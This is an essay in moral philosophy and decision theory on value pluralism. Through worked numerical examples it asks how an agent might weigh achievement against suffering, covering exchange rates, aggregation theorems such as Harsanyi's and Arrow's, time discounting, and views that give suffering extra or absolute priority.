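Tucker, in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, argues that philosophers have used "value pluralism" to name two views. Weak pluralists hold that several properties can make things good. Strong pluralists hold that there are several irreducible kinds of goodness, and that pleasure and wisdom, for example, may be good in different ways. Tucker thinks strong pluralists cannot have a common scale. We could add a person's temperature in Fahrenheit to their IQ, but the total would measure neither heat nor intelligence. If a sum of two kinds of goodness did measure value, the two kinds would be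 components of a single, more basic kind.

The dilemma is therefore a serious problem for strong pluralists, at least if they want every choice to have a right answer. But an agent can value achievement and the avoidance of suffering for their own sakes without being a strong pluralist. It needs only two basic reasons why outcomes are better or worse, which Tucker's weak pluralism allows.

Some philosophers have looked for a measure that combines values without replacing them. Ruth Chang imagines a philosophy department choosing between a highly original candidate who knows little about the history of philosophy and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. The department should choose the original candidate, who has more philosophical talent. Chang calls talent a "covering value", a broader value that includes originality and historical knowledge and determines how much each counts. James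 Griffin and Michael Stocker make similar proposals, and Heathwood finds it hard to tell whether these proposals do more than rename a super-value.

In 2023 the philosopher Christian Blum answered this suspicion by asking which value explains which. Someone has philosophical talent partly because they are original, not the other way round, so originality is more fundamental than philosophical talent, the standard the department uses to weigh it. Similarly, a year may be good overall because of the achievement in it and the suffering it avoids, in which case "good overall" is not a deeper value that those two serve. Blum thinks all conflicts between fundamental values work like the hiring case, and that anyone who disagrees must explain why that case is special. His general claim relies heavily on one example, but one clear case is enough to show that a common standard need not be more basic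 than the things it compares.

Blum also divides monists and pluralists into radicals and moderates. Radical pluralists deny that fundamental values have any common standard, while moderate pluralists accept one. Radical monists think only the quantity of the single value matters, while moderate monists think its quality matters too. Blum concludes that the moderate versions of both views can answer the usual objections and that further debate should concentrate on them. He doesn't rule out either one, but he thinks moderate pluralists can still better explain why valuable things seem so varied.

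### What makes a rate principled

A covering value still has to give its parts particular weights. Mason doubts that these weights could simply be stipulated, in the way that a martini just is a certain proportion of gin and vermouth, because that would not explain why they are right. Likewise, the agent that demands two points of achievement for each point of suffering needs a reason to demand two rather than one or three.

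The monist says that without a deeper value to fix the exchange rate, the choice is arbitrary. It is arbitrary in the sense that the agent has no further reason for the rate, but it isn't random, since the agent applies the same rate every time and someone who knew the rate could predict what it would do. Thomas Nagel thinks a person can do without a further reason, because practical wisdom, the faculty of judgement that Aristotle described, lets people reach reasonable decisions that they cannot justify further. Mason worries that this makes judgement a kind of magical vision. I share some of this worry, because it is hard to distinguish a person who sees that two is the right rate from one who merely prefers it.

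But monists also reach a point where they can give no further reason. Heathwood considers the complaint that pluralists cannot explain why their list contains just these goods. The pluralist can reply that monists must also explain why their list contains just one. If the lack of a further reason makes a rate of exchange arbitrary, it would seem to make the monist's choice of value arbitrary too. The monist has fewer unexplained starting points, since the pluralist needs two values and a rate. But Patricia Marino argues that having fewer principles does not make an explanation better if there really are several values.

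A second value can be useful even without a rate for trading it off against the first. An agent that does not know how to compare Expedition with Quiet can still prefer Expedition-plus to Expedition because of the extra success. If it gave up achievement as a final value, it would lose its reason for that preference.

### Whether monists avoid the problem

Toothache, grief and humiliation are all forms of suffering, but they feel very different. Someone who cares only about suffering still has to decide whether a day of agony is worse than a year of mild backache. A hedonist must also decide how much pleasure makes up for a given pain.

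Moen (2012), in *Because it feels good*, answers that pleasure and pain are opposite ends of one dimension along which all experiences vary. Heathwood is also inclined to think that people can compare them, and mentions a theory that would explain why. On this theory, pleasant experiences are roughly those people want while they are having them, and painful ones are those they want not to be having. We can then compare a pleasure with a pain by comparing how strong the two desires are. If that works, it is hard to see why we couldn't compare achievement with suffering in the same way, since an agent can also want to achieve something and want to avoid suffering.

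Mill made the problem harder by holding that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. Blum asks how five units of the pleasure of a lifetime's achievement compare with a million units of the pleasure of ice cream. Mill's test was to ask people who had experienced both kinds of pleasure which they preferred. A pluralist could ask similar judges about the Expedition and Quiet years. A radical monist avoids Blum's question by counting every unit of pleasure equally, whatever its source, but must then accept that enough of the pleasure of ice cream is better than the pleasure of a lifetime's achievement.

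Some monists need weights within their single value. A different commenter on the morphine case suggested that a monist could justify giving the drug to Alice by giving bad states more weight when adding up welfare. Welfare is still the only value, but the monist must now say how much more weight bad states get, and welfare alone doesn't determine that.

Sidgwick thought pleasure was the only thing good for a person and the only thing good from the point of view of the universe. His two ultimate ends, a person's own good and the good of everyone, therefore consisted of the same thing. Yet he could find no way to settle conflicts between them, and he feared that this reduced the "Cosmos of Duty" to chaos.

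### Moen's argument from clustering

Moen also has an argument for monism that doesn't depend on exchange rates. *An Argument for Hedonism* (Moen 2016) says that a hedonist needs to show that pleasure is intrinsically good and pain intrinsically bad, and then that nothing else is intrinsically good or bad. For the second claim, Moen's earlier work offers what he calls the cluster challenge. Knowledge, freedom, virtue and the other items on pluralists' lists consistently serve as means to pleasure or to avoiding pain. Hedonists can say that this is why people value them. Pluralists seem to need some other explanation of why these supposedly independent goods have this in common.

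One explanation is that people enjoy getting what they already care about. A mathematician who wants to prove a theorem for its own sake will probably be delighted to succeed, and that delight results from valuing the proof. Achievement can also be good both for its own sake and for the pleasure it brings, so evidence of the pleasure is not evidence that achievement has no other value. Moen's challenge still weakens the case for any good whose only support is that people feel strongly about it. But the challenge is strongest for goods that reliably bring pleasure, and many achievements involve years of misery followed by brief satisfaction.

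### Regret for the lesser good

Pluralists have their own argument, based on the experience of making hard choices. Stocker imagines choosing between a pleasant day on the beach and a discussion of philosophy that would bring some insight. Even if the beach is better, a person who chooses it may still regret the lost insight. Heathwood contrasts this with choosing a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one, where it would be silly to regret missing the medium one because the large one contains everything good about it. Williams and Stocker conclude that it is rational to regret missing a worse option only if that option offered a different kind of value. On this view, an agent that rightly chooses Quiet can regret missing the journey because avoiding suffering does not replace the lost achievement.

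Hurka (1996), though a pluralist, denies that the argument refutes monism. He thinks regret makes sense whenever the greater good does not include the lesser one, even if both are good for the same reason. If you give ten units of pleasure to one person when you could have given five to another, the pleasure the second person misses is not part of the first person's. The same is true of a pleasure today and a pleasure tomorrow, or of the pleasures of eating bagels and discussing philosophy. Hurka says people should care about each good in proportion to its value, which means feeling some regret for the lesser good even when they are more pleased about the greater one.

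Hooker (1996) found this reply conclusive, but Stocker (1996) did not. Stocker agrees that one can regret the second person's loss, but only because each person matters separately, which he counts as a form of pluralism. A difference of place alone would not be enough, since nobody has reason to regret seeing *Fargo* at one cinema when they would have had exactly the same pleasure at another. He adds that a clever theorist can make any theory look monist by moving the differences into the rule that connects goods with right action, for example by making benefits to one's own child count for more.

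Hurka replies that Stocker assumes what he needs to prove. For Hurka, a theory is monist if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good, whatever it implies about regret. Mason thinks this still leaves something out. A hedonist values pleasure, not pleasure for a particular person, so when someone else gets more pleasure there is no moral loss, though one may feel sorry for the person who missed out. Moen suggests that such regret comes from emotional attachment. Blum disagrees, because an observer with no attachment to a forest can still see something to regret when a mayor rightly builds a road through it.

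If we count values by explanations, as Heathwood and Hurka both do, Hurka has the stronger argument here. Regretting the missed journey doesn't prove that achievement is a separate final value, since a hedonist could regret missing its distinctive pleasures. The case for achievement has to come from comparisons like the one between Trudy and Flora, where the pleasures are equal. But regret does resolve Ajantaival's worry that an agent with two goals it can never fully satisfy must be divided against itself, because an agent can have a settled rate of exchange between its goals, choose the quiet year without hesitation, and still wish it could have reached the pole.

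## Combining values by weights

An agent with a settled rate of exchange can write its objective as a formula. Let A be the achievement in a year, S the suffering, and w the number of points of achievement that the agent demands for each extra point of suffering. Then

U = A − w × S

and the agent prefers the year with the higher U. The number w is its weight on suffering.

Expedition gets 10 − 6w and Quiet gets 4 − w. The two are equal when w = 1.2, where each gets 2.8. At any lower weight Expedition wins, and at any higher weight Quiet does. At exactly 1.2 the agent is indifferent, and the extra half-point in either plus version is enough to break the tie. The order of all four years depends on w as follows:

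| Weight on suffering | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1.1 | Expedition-plus, Expedition, Quiet-plus, Quiet |
| Between 1.1 and 1.2 | Expedition-plus, Quiet-plus, Expedition, Quiet |
| Between 1.2 and 1.3 | Quiet-plus, Expedition-plus, Quiet, Expedition |
| Above 1.3 | Quiet-plus, Quiet, Expedition-plus, Expedition |

So the agent doesn't need to know its weight exactly. If it is sure that w is below 1.1, it can rank all four years. If it is sure only that w is between 1 and 1.5, it can't yet choose between Expedition and Quiet.

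The size of w depends on the units used to score achievement and suffering. If we scored suffering out of 100 instead of 10, Expedition would get 60 and Quiet 10, and they would tie at w = 0.12 instead of 1.2. Every choice would stay the same as long as we also divided w by 10. A weight of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that suffering matters 20% more than achievement.

### What adding up takes for granted

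The formula assumes that a point of suffering always offsets the same amount of achievement, whether the year is miserable or comfortable. This doesn't follow from preferring more achievement and less suffering. An agent that ranks years by A × (10 − S) has both preferences as long as suffering stays below 10. But to accept one more point of suffering, it would need only half a point more achievement in the quiet year and over three points more on the expedition.

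Adding also limits which preferences between gambles the formula can represent. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of Expedition, at (10, 6), or Quiet, at (4, 1), and another gives an even chance of (10, 1) or (4, 6). Both gambles offer the same chances of each level of achievement and of each level of suffering, so the formula gives them equal expected utility at any weight. Someone who dreads a year of great suffering with little achievement would prefer the first gamble, and no choice of w can represent that preference.

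This kind of independence between values is different from the Independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concerns lotteries. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that a condition of the same form is plausible for lotteries but that few people's preferences satisfy it for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. A lottery produces only one of its outcomes, so the others can't affect how good that outcome is. Milk and sugar go into the same cup, so the value of adding one can depend on how much there is of the other, and the same is true of achievement and suffering in the same year. The agent that multiplies can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms by maximising the average of A × (10 − S), without adding its values together.

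### Harsanyi's theorem with values in place of persons

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which adding is compulsory. His theorem was about combining the preferences of different people into a ranking for society, but the mathematics works equally well for one agent's values. It needs four conditions:

1. The ranking of lotteries by achievement alone satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
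2. So does the ranking of lotteries by suffering alone.
3. So does the agent's overall ranking.
4. If two lotteries are equally good for achievement and equally good for suffering, the agent is indifferent between them overall.

The last condition is called Pareto indifference. Given all four conditions, the agent's overall utility is a constant plus a weighted sum of the utilities from the two separate rankings. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) stresses that the same weights must apply in every situation. If we also require that a gain in one value with no loss in the other counts as an overall gain, both weights are positive.

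By the fourth condition, a lottery's overall utility depends only on two numbers, its expected utility for achievement and its expected utility for avoiding suffering. Suppose we toss a fair coin to decide between two lotteries. Both numbers for the combined lottery are halfway between those of the originals, and by the third condition so is its overall utility. With a biased coin, all three are averages weighted by the coin's probabilities. If we plot overall utility as a height above the two numbers, only a flat surface behaves this way, so overall utility is a constant plus a weighted sum of the two numbers.

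Wedgwood's *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem* uses this result to argue that the reasons for and against an action add up. He has in mind values such as fidelity, fairness and self-interest. In one respect the result suits a single agent better than a society, because it assumes that all the rankings use the same probabilities. That assumption is doubtful for people who disagree about the facts, but one agent can assess all its values using the same beliefs.

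Wedgwood thinks a reasonable agent may prefer 100 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 200 or nothing, even when well-being is the only value involved. Judging the options by their expected units would require the agent to be indifferent, since both come to 100. Wedgwood therefore lets each extra unit add less to the strength of the reason than the one before. The theorem allows this because the utilities it adds up may be curved functions of the scores. To get U = A − w × S exactly, the agent must also be neutral about risk in each score.

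The person who preferred the gamble between Expedition and Quiet violates the fourth condition, because the other gamble was just as good for each value taken separately. But the preference doesn't look irrational, and anyone who shares it has a reason to reject the condition, or at least to ask whether the person cares about something besides achievement and suffering.

### Where the weights come from

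Any agent that picks a positive w and maximises expected U has complete and transitive preferences that also satisfy Continuity and Independence. Such an agent holds two final values coherently, even by the strictest of the usual formal standards. This result doesn't depend on Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem adds that an agent that accepts the four conditions must combine its values in a weighted sum.

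A weighted sum doesn't tell the agent which weights to use. If an agent is indifferent between Expedition and Quiet, we can work out that its w is 1.2, but this doesn't help an agent that is still deciding between them. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) describes the weights in Harsanyi's theorem as almost arbitrary unless we fix the utility functions first. For example, doubling every achievement utility and halving the weight on achievement leaves the sum unchanged.

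Wedgwood thinks the weights come from the agent's practical reason, as a judgement of how important the values are relative to each other. He suggests that the agent's situation might dictate a single correct weighting, or might only rule some weightings out, so that a saintly person who gives great weight to morality and a less saintly one who gives more to self-interest may be equally reasonable. He leaves open what makes a weighting reasonable, but sees no reason to think the question has no answer.

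There is still an argument for having some constant weight. *A fungibility theorem*, a post restating a result by Stuart Armstrong, starts from an agent with no overall ranking, only a list of values it can measure. Suppose the agent can choose a policy for all its future decisions, including a randomised one, and it chooses a policy that no other beats on one value without doing worse on another. Then that policy maximises some weighted sum of the values.

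An agent that changes the weight it gives to suffering can lose achievement without reducing its suffering. For example, on Monday it might give up two points of achievement to avoid one point of suffering, and on Tuesday accept one point of suffering to gain one point of achievement. It has then suffered as much as if it had refused both trades, and achieved one point less. With a constant weight of 1.5 on suffering, it would have refused both.

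One commenter objected that an agent might choose an unbeaten option every time and still use different weights for different sets of options. The reply was that if the agent has probabilities for the sets it will face, it can assess its whole way of choosing in advance, and an unbeaten way of choosing again corresponds to using the same weights throughout. This seems right for an agent that can plan its whole life. Either way, the argument doesn't favour 1.5 over 1.2, since an agent that had kept to 1.2 all week would also have refused both trades.

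### When each value supplies only an order

So far the scores have been real quantities. Suppose instead that the agent can rank the years by achievement and by suffering, but can't say how large any difference is. Expedition's 10 and Quiet's 4 then mean only that Expedition contains more achievement. We could replace the 10 with a 9 without changing how the four years rank by achievement. But at w = 1.2 this would lower Expedition's U from 2.8 to 1.8, and Quiet would then have the highest U. The weighted sum depends on the sizes of the differences, and this agent doesn't have that information.

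An obvious alternative is to let the values vote. This already causes trouble with two values. Expedition-plus and Quiet get one vote each and tie, as do Quiet and Expedition. Yet Expedition-plus beats Expedition, so the ranking is not transitive. With three values, voting can go in a circle. Suppose the agent also values helping other people, and one of its options is Hospital, a year of exhausting work in a field hospital:

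| Option | Achievement | Suffering | Help to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedition | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Hospital | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Quiet | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Expedition beats Hospital on achievement and suffering. Hospital beats Quiet on achievement and help. Quiet beats Expedition on suffering and help. Each year therefore beats one of the others by two values to one and loses to the other by the same margin.

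The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a defect of voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces his result as an answer to the question of how to derive a social ordering from people's preferences. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, restate it for words such as "healthy" and "good", whose application depends on several dimensions. With at least three options and a finite number of values, no procedure for ranking the options overall can meet all of these conditions:

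- It uses only the order of the options on each value, with no information about amounts and no comparisons between values.
- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- The procedure works for every possible combination of orders.
- An option that is better on every value is better overall.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how those two do on each value.
- No single value always decides.

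If all six conditions applied to "healthy", we could say that Suzy is healthier than Bill in some respect but never that she is healthier overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find that implausible for most such words. They think the best solutions are to give up the first condition or the second. Giving up the second would mean accepting an overall ranking with gaps or cycles.

Susan Hurley argued that the theorem shouldn't worry value pluralists, because the third condition makes no sense for values. Voters can change their minds about a candidate, but a fully described year couldn't contain a different amount of suffering and still be the same year. Hedden and Nebel (2024) reply in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* that this may not help much, because similar impossibility results follow even when each option's standing on each value is fixed, as long as there are enough different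 options.

Giving up the first condition works better. If the scores in the table measure real amounts, the agent can keep its weight of 1.2 on suffering and give help a weight of 1. Hospital then gets 6.4, Quiet 5.8 and Expedition 3.8. If help has a weight of 0.5, the order becomes Quiet, Expedition, Hospital. The agent still has to choose its weights, but any choice gives each option a single total, and ranking the options by their totals can't produce a cycle.

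As well as measuring each value, the agent must specify how much of one is worth a given amount of another. According to Danan, Philippe Mongin showed in 1994 that if the inputs are expected-utility functions rather than bare rankings, Pareto indifference and Arrow's condition about pairs of options together yield a weighted sum whose weights stay the same whatever the functions are. A fixed rate of exchange is therefore compatible with the condition about pairs, but it conflicts with Arrow's ban on using amounts and comparisons.

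Hedden and Nebel doubt that comparisons between values make sense. It seems nonsensical to them to compare how much a person knows with how much pleasure the person feels. But the agent only needs to compare how much the knowledge and the pleasure are worth, not how much there is of each, as in Heathwood's example of enjoyment and understanding.

Values may also come on different types of scale. Perhaps suffering has a natural zero and one pain can be twice as bad as another, while achievements can only be put in order. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that, with mixed scales like these, some of the values can't affect the ranking at all if it is complete and transitive, meets conditions similar to Arrow's, and doesn't jump in response to tiny changes. The agent could score each year's achievement by counting how many of the other years it beats, which would give Expedition-plus 3, Expedition 2,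 Quiet-plus 1 and Quiet 0. But then adding a fifth year of middling achievement would raise Expedition's score without changing anything about the expedition. Hedden and Nebel think the best response is to reject the theorem's assumption about how the type of scale restricts the ways of combining values. An agent that starts measuring suffering in half-points can certainly keep the same ranking by halving the weight it gives suffering.

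### When values interact

Ruth Chang argues that improving something in one respect can make it worse overall. More pleasure might make a life worse by unbalancing it, and a murder-mystery epilogue might add a kind of literary merit to *Pride and Prejudice* while making it a worse novel. If she is right, no formula in which more of any good always raises the total can be correct.

Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, give numbers for the first case. One life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. They suggest that if balance matters in itself, it can be added to the list of values and scored, for instance, as minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning. The balanced life then gets 0 for balance and the lopsided one gets −100, so the totals are 100 and 50. The lopsided life is worse overall, but it is also worse in balance, so the case no longer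 shows that a life can be better in one respect, worse in none, and still worse overall.

Balance can also matter without being a separate value. If each score contributes its square root, a life at (49, 49) gets 7 + 7 = 14 and a life at (100, 0) gets only 10, even though its scores add up to more. More pleasure always helps on this view, but it helps less when there is already plenty. Hedden and Muñoz treat the idea of too much of a good thing similarly. Willingness to take risks makes a person reckless past a certain point, so the virtue is being close to the right amount of it.

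The same fix works for the person who dreads suffering that achieves little. We can add a third score for suffering in vain, equal to the amount by which a year's suffering exceeds its achievement. A year at (4, 6) gets 2, and the other three years in the two gambles get 0. The gambles now differ in something the agent cares about, so Harsanyi's fourth condition no longer requires indifference between them, and the agent can again combine the scores by adding.

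This repair may be too easy, because if an agent can add a new value whenever the sum gives the wrong answer, the claim that values add up rules out very little. The new value also depends on the old ones, and Hedden and Nebel warn that such connections undermine the assumption, common in these theorems, that each value can vary freely. Wedgwood also warns against counting things twice. An agent that gave a year extra points for being admirable would count the year's achievement again if that achievement was what made the year admirable. Suffering in vain seems to avoid this problem, because many people mind it over and above the suffering itself, but adding it gives the agent three final values and two weights to find.

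Cristian Constantinescu raises the opposite worry, that some improvements are too small to count. He asks whether two mildly insightful extra lines would make a David Lodge novel better. If not, Expedition-plus might be no better than Expedition. Hedden and Muñoz answer that if the lines make the book more insightful and no worse in any other way, they make it slightly better. For the same reason, Expedition-plus scores half a point higher than Expedition under the formula at every weight.

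### When values are discounted at different rates

Many people care less about things further in the future. A yearly discount factor of 0.95 means that a point of achievement a year from now counts as 0.95 of a point today. Suppose an agent uses that factor for achievement but 0.8 for suffering, so it cares much less about distant suffering than about suffering today. It gives suffering a weight of 1.2 and is considering a project that would bring 10 points of achievement and 10 of suffering.

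| Time until the project | Achievement, discounted | Suffering, discounted and weighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 9.03 | 7.68 | +1.35 |
| One year | 9.50 | 9.60 | −0.10 |
| None | 10.00 | 12.00 | −2.00 |

The agent signs up two years ahead and pulls out on the day, though it has learned nothing new about the project. If it had used a yearly discount factor of 0.9 for both values, the totals would have been −1.62, −1.80 and −2.00, and it would never have signed up. Governments can have the same problem. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) cites work by Jackson and Yariv on how a planner who combines many people's different discount rates can become inconsistent over time.

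Pitis gives an example in which the agent changes its mind every day. Each day it can work or play. Play is worth 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Working for ever is worth 3.00 in total, and playing for ever is worth 1.00. The best plan, worth 3.20, is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, so it plays again. It ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the plans Pitis compares and is equally bad every day by the agent's own standards.

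Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each value's ranking satisfies the expected-utility axioms and is consistent over time, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices match tomorrow's preferences. If the values can have different discount factors, no overall ranking can meet these two conditions while also respecting Pareto indifference and giving every value some influence. When two plans are equally good for achievement, only suffering separates them, so the overall ranking must discount the difference by a factor of 0.8 a year. When two plans are equal in suffering, it must use 0.95 instead, and a single ranking that satisfies the axioms and stays consistent over time can't use both factors.

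The proof assumes that the agent's preferences about the future don't depend on its past. Without that assumption, an agent can avoid the proof's conclusion by multiplying each value's weight by that value's discount factor as time passes. The agent that signed up for the project two years ahead started with weights of 1 on achievement and 1.2 on suffering. By the day of the project, these have become about 0.90 and 0.77, the total is still +1.35, and the agent goes ahead. An agent that starts with the original weights and first hears about the same project that morning would turn it down.

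An agent that combines values with different discount factors has to remember when it started. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two owners of a hotel, each earning $3 million a year. For a single payment of $1 million each, they could expand it and earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice's yearly discount factor is two-thirds and Bob's is one-third, so Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. The plan with the highest combined value is to wait exactly two years and then expand. The hotel is the same in the third year as in the first, so whoever carries out the plan must count the years. The paper proves that a plan that depends only on the current situation and the time elapsed can always maximise the combined value.

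The drawback of this kind of consistency is that the agent's weight on suffering, relative to achievement, falls by about 16% a year, from 1.2 to about 0.2 after ten years. The agent would then accept more than four points of suffering for one of achievement, only because it once cared little about pain that was ten years away. Pitis doesn't think early preferences should determine the agent's choices forever either, and proposes mixing the inherited weights with the agent's current ones at each step, so that old plans gradually lose their influence.

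An agent can avoid these problems by discounting both values at the same rate, which seems better for final values. Work and play differ in Pitis's example partly because the benefits of work arrive later, and an agent can account for that by recording when each benefit arrives. This difference in timing gives it no reason to think that suffering matters less because it is two years away, or that suffering should be discounted faster than achievement.

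## Giving suffering extra weight or absolute priority

Someone who values both achievement and the avoidance of suffering may feel that suffering matters more. The formula A − w × S can't express this directly, because the size of w depends on the units for the two scores. Philosophers have mostly discussed whether pain matters more than pleasure. Both have intensities, so it may be possible to compare equal amounts of them.

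### Whether pain is worse than pleasure is good

Bentham and Sidgwick held that a pain is exactly as bad as a pleasure of the same intensity is good. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, describes two ways to disagree. An extreme view, that pleasure is not good at all, implies that a life with many intense pleasures and a few mild pains is not worth living. Hurka finds a moderate view more plausible, that pleasure is good but equally intense pain is bad to a greater degree.

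Jamie Mayerfeld defends the moderate view by imagining a drug that gives people joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. He thinks giving someone this drug would clearly be less important than giving the same person an anaesthetic. Mathison shares the intuition but sees another explanation for it. The worst pains humans can feel are more intense than any human pleasure, perhaps only because of how we evolved, so people who try to imagine a matching joy probably imagine a weaker one.

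Mathison therefore prefers to compare pains with pains and pleasures with pleasures. Mayerfeld thinks that twelve hours of extreme torture would be worse suffering than a lifetime of low-level misery without close friends or any sense of accomplishment. Pleasure doesn't seem to work this way, since few people would prefer twelve hours of euphoria to a lifetime of mild pleasures. Mathison concludes that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, while the goodness of pleasure does not.

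This is some evidence that the two curves have different shapes, but it doesn't show that pain is worse at every intensity. If a pleasure of intensity x has a value of x, and a pain of intensity x has a disvalue of x²/10, then a pain of intensity 5 has a disvalue of only 2.5, and an equally intense pleasure would outweigh it. Pain would outweigh equally intense pleasure only above intensity 10.

Even so, the acceleration is useful to an agent that cares about achievement, because it compares suffering only with other suffering. Hurka suggests, for example, that relieving one person's intense pain may matter more than relieving two other people's pains of just over half that intensity. If the suffering scores of the four years reflect intensity, an agent can apply a similar weighting by ranking the years by A − S²/5. The first point of suffering then offsets 0.2 points of achievement, and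 the sixth offsets 2.2. Quiet scores 3.8 and Expedition 2.8, so the agent stays at home. It would go if the journey brought more than 11 points of achievement for the same suffering.

### Whether pleasure and pain share a unit

Woodard points out that the moderate view makes sense only if we can define equal amounts of pleasure and pain without mentioning their value. Otherwise "equal" might just mean that the pleasure is as good as the pain is bad, and the view would be false by definition. Some psychologists believe that people can match the loudness of a sound to the sweetness of a taste, so perhaps they can also match the pleasure of a warm bath to the pain of being cold. Woodard isn't confident that he can, and suspects that his judgements of intensity already reflect how much he thinks each experience matters.

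Mathison borrows a test of intensity from Hurka that doesn't mention value. The more intense a pleasure or pain is, the more of a person's attention it takes up. This works well for severe pain, which can make it impossible to think about anything else. It works less well for pleasure, since filling in a dull but difficult form can also take up all of someone's attention.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that subtracting pain from pleasure is meaningful. He was replying to Carl Shulman, who had argued that ideal hardware could produce as many units of pleasure as of pain from the same energy. Knutsson compares this to asking whether it takes more energy to produce a "fearon", a unit of fear, or a "pridon", a unit of pride. Nobody could answer without knowing what the units are. One proposed unit is the smallest difference a person can notice, but a being that notices many small steps in its pain need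 not suffer more severely than one that notices few.

In a short video, Benthamite suggests a way to define units of happiness and suffering. One unit of happiness is what the happiest possible brain made from a certain number of elementary particles would feel. One unit of suffering is what a brain made from the same number of particles would feel if it were arranged to suffer as much as possible. This puts both on one scale, but counting energy instead of particles might give a different scale, and neither choice shows that the two brains feel equally intensely.

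In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord argues that the lack of a common unit for happiness and suffering is a problem for giving suffering extra weight. If we measure both by their moral importance, a unit of each matters equally by definition. If we measure them by how much they affect a person's wellbeing, extra weight can leave everyone worse off. Suppose everyone in a group would accept five units of suffering to gain ten of happiness. Anyone who gives suffering more than twice the weight of happiness must object to the trade, even though it benefits everyone in the group.

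If Mathison is right that people can compare the intensity of pleasure and pain, intensity would be a third way to measure them. Mathison also thinks that pain reduces wellbeing more than equally intense pleasure increases it, so a trade that his view counts as bad is bad for the person who makes it. Ord's objection applies even less to an agent that weighs its own achievement against its own suffering, because its w is only a rate of exchange between the two and doesn't overrule an earlier judgment about what is good for it.

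Diary evidence suggests that bad events produce more feeling than good ones, but not that a given amount of bad feeling counts for more, so it doesn't supply a rate for weighing suffering against happiness. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, describes a study in which people recorded their feelings for 56 days while raters judged how good or bad each day's events would be for an average person. On days when good and bad events were about evenly matched, people reported significantly more negative feeling than positive. Larsen and Prizmic estimated from findings in this area that bad is about 3.14 times as strong as good.

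Shriver also discusses James Griffin's suggestion that we could rescale, and say that what looked like three units of pleasure was really one. Shriver replies that pleasure and suffering are different kinds of experience. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system still make the facial expressions of pleasure when they taste sugar, but they no longer try to get it. But suffering always comes with a desire for it to end. If this is right, we shouldn't assume that pleasure and pain affect welfare in the same way, but we still have no figure for how much more pain matters.

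*Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* (2025) gives a different explanation. Pain motivates us to pursue certain ends but also distracts us from pursuing them. Someone with a burnt hand, for example, urgently wants cold water but finds it harder to think where the nearest tap is. The paper argues that almost any system for alerting us to problems and directing us to solutions will have this fault.

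This makes the extra badness of pain instrumental. If frostbite distracts an explorer from navigating, the journey's achievement score already includes that loss, so an agent that also gave suffering more weight for this reason would count the loss twice.

### Absolute priority and threshold priority

Some people think that no amount of other goods can outweigh suffering. Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, and that we should demand the least amount of avoidable suffering for all. R. N. Smart named this position negative utilitarianism in 1958, and objected that it would favour destroying the world, since that would prevent all future suffering. According to Ord, Popper replied that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

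Ord distinguishes several views that go by this name. On the most extreme, only suffering counts, which leaves no room for achievement as a final value. The mildest just gives suffering extra weight. Two others let an agent keep both values without a fixed rate of exchange. Applied to achievement, they are:

- **Absolute priority:** any reduction in suffering, however small, is better than any gain in achievement, however large. Achievement decides only between options with equal suffering.
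- **Threshold priority:** only unbearable suffering has this priority. When options contain equal amounts of it, the agent trades achievement against other suffering at an ordinary rate.

Absolute priority is the rule that ranked the four years without a rate of exchange, with Quiet-plus first and Expedition last. If none of the years contains unbearable suffering, an agent with threshold priority that gives other suffering a weight of 1 scores Expedition-plus at 4.5, Expedition at 4, Quiet-plus at 3.5 and Quiet at 3. If we add Ordeal, a journey with 1,000 points of achievement and one hour of unbearable pain, the agent ranks it last, and would still do so if the journey had a million points of achievement.

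Absolute priority for suffering is very hard to believe. Ord imagines a paradise in which someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, and the pleasure of smelling the rose already outweighs the pain. If the only way to prevent the prick were to reduce everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes, absolute priority would require it. It would also require an explorer to give up reaching the pole to avoid a blister. Schopenhauer, whom the Center for Reducing Suffering quotes, held that his present well-being could not undo his earlier sufferings. That is true, but a year that includes both the pole and the blister can be worth choosing even if reaching the pole doesn't undo the blister.

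Threshold priority is easier to defend. In *Pessimism about the Future*, Roger Crisp considers an hour of torture by electric shock, which one victim said felt like having every bone in the body broken at once. Crisp thinks it is as reasonable to believe that no amount of pleasure could make up for this hour as to believe that some amount could. He says the same of accomplishments, relationships and knowledge. He doesn't claim to prove this, and he admits that most people judging the question have never experienced severe torture. Even those who have may not remember how bad it was. Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, wrote that she could remember having been in pain but not how it felt.

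Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives a more formal argument about whether enough happy lives can make up for one life of extreme suffering. He shows that they can't if we accept two claims, along with completeness, transitivity and the assumption that unaffected people make no difference to a comparison. The first claim is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. Mogensen aims to find out what we would have to give up to avoid the conclusion, and doesn't say that we should accept it.

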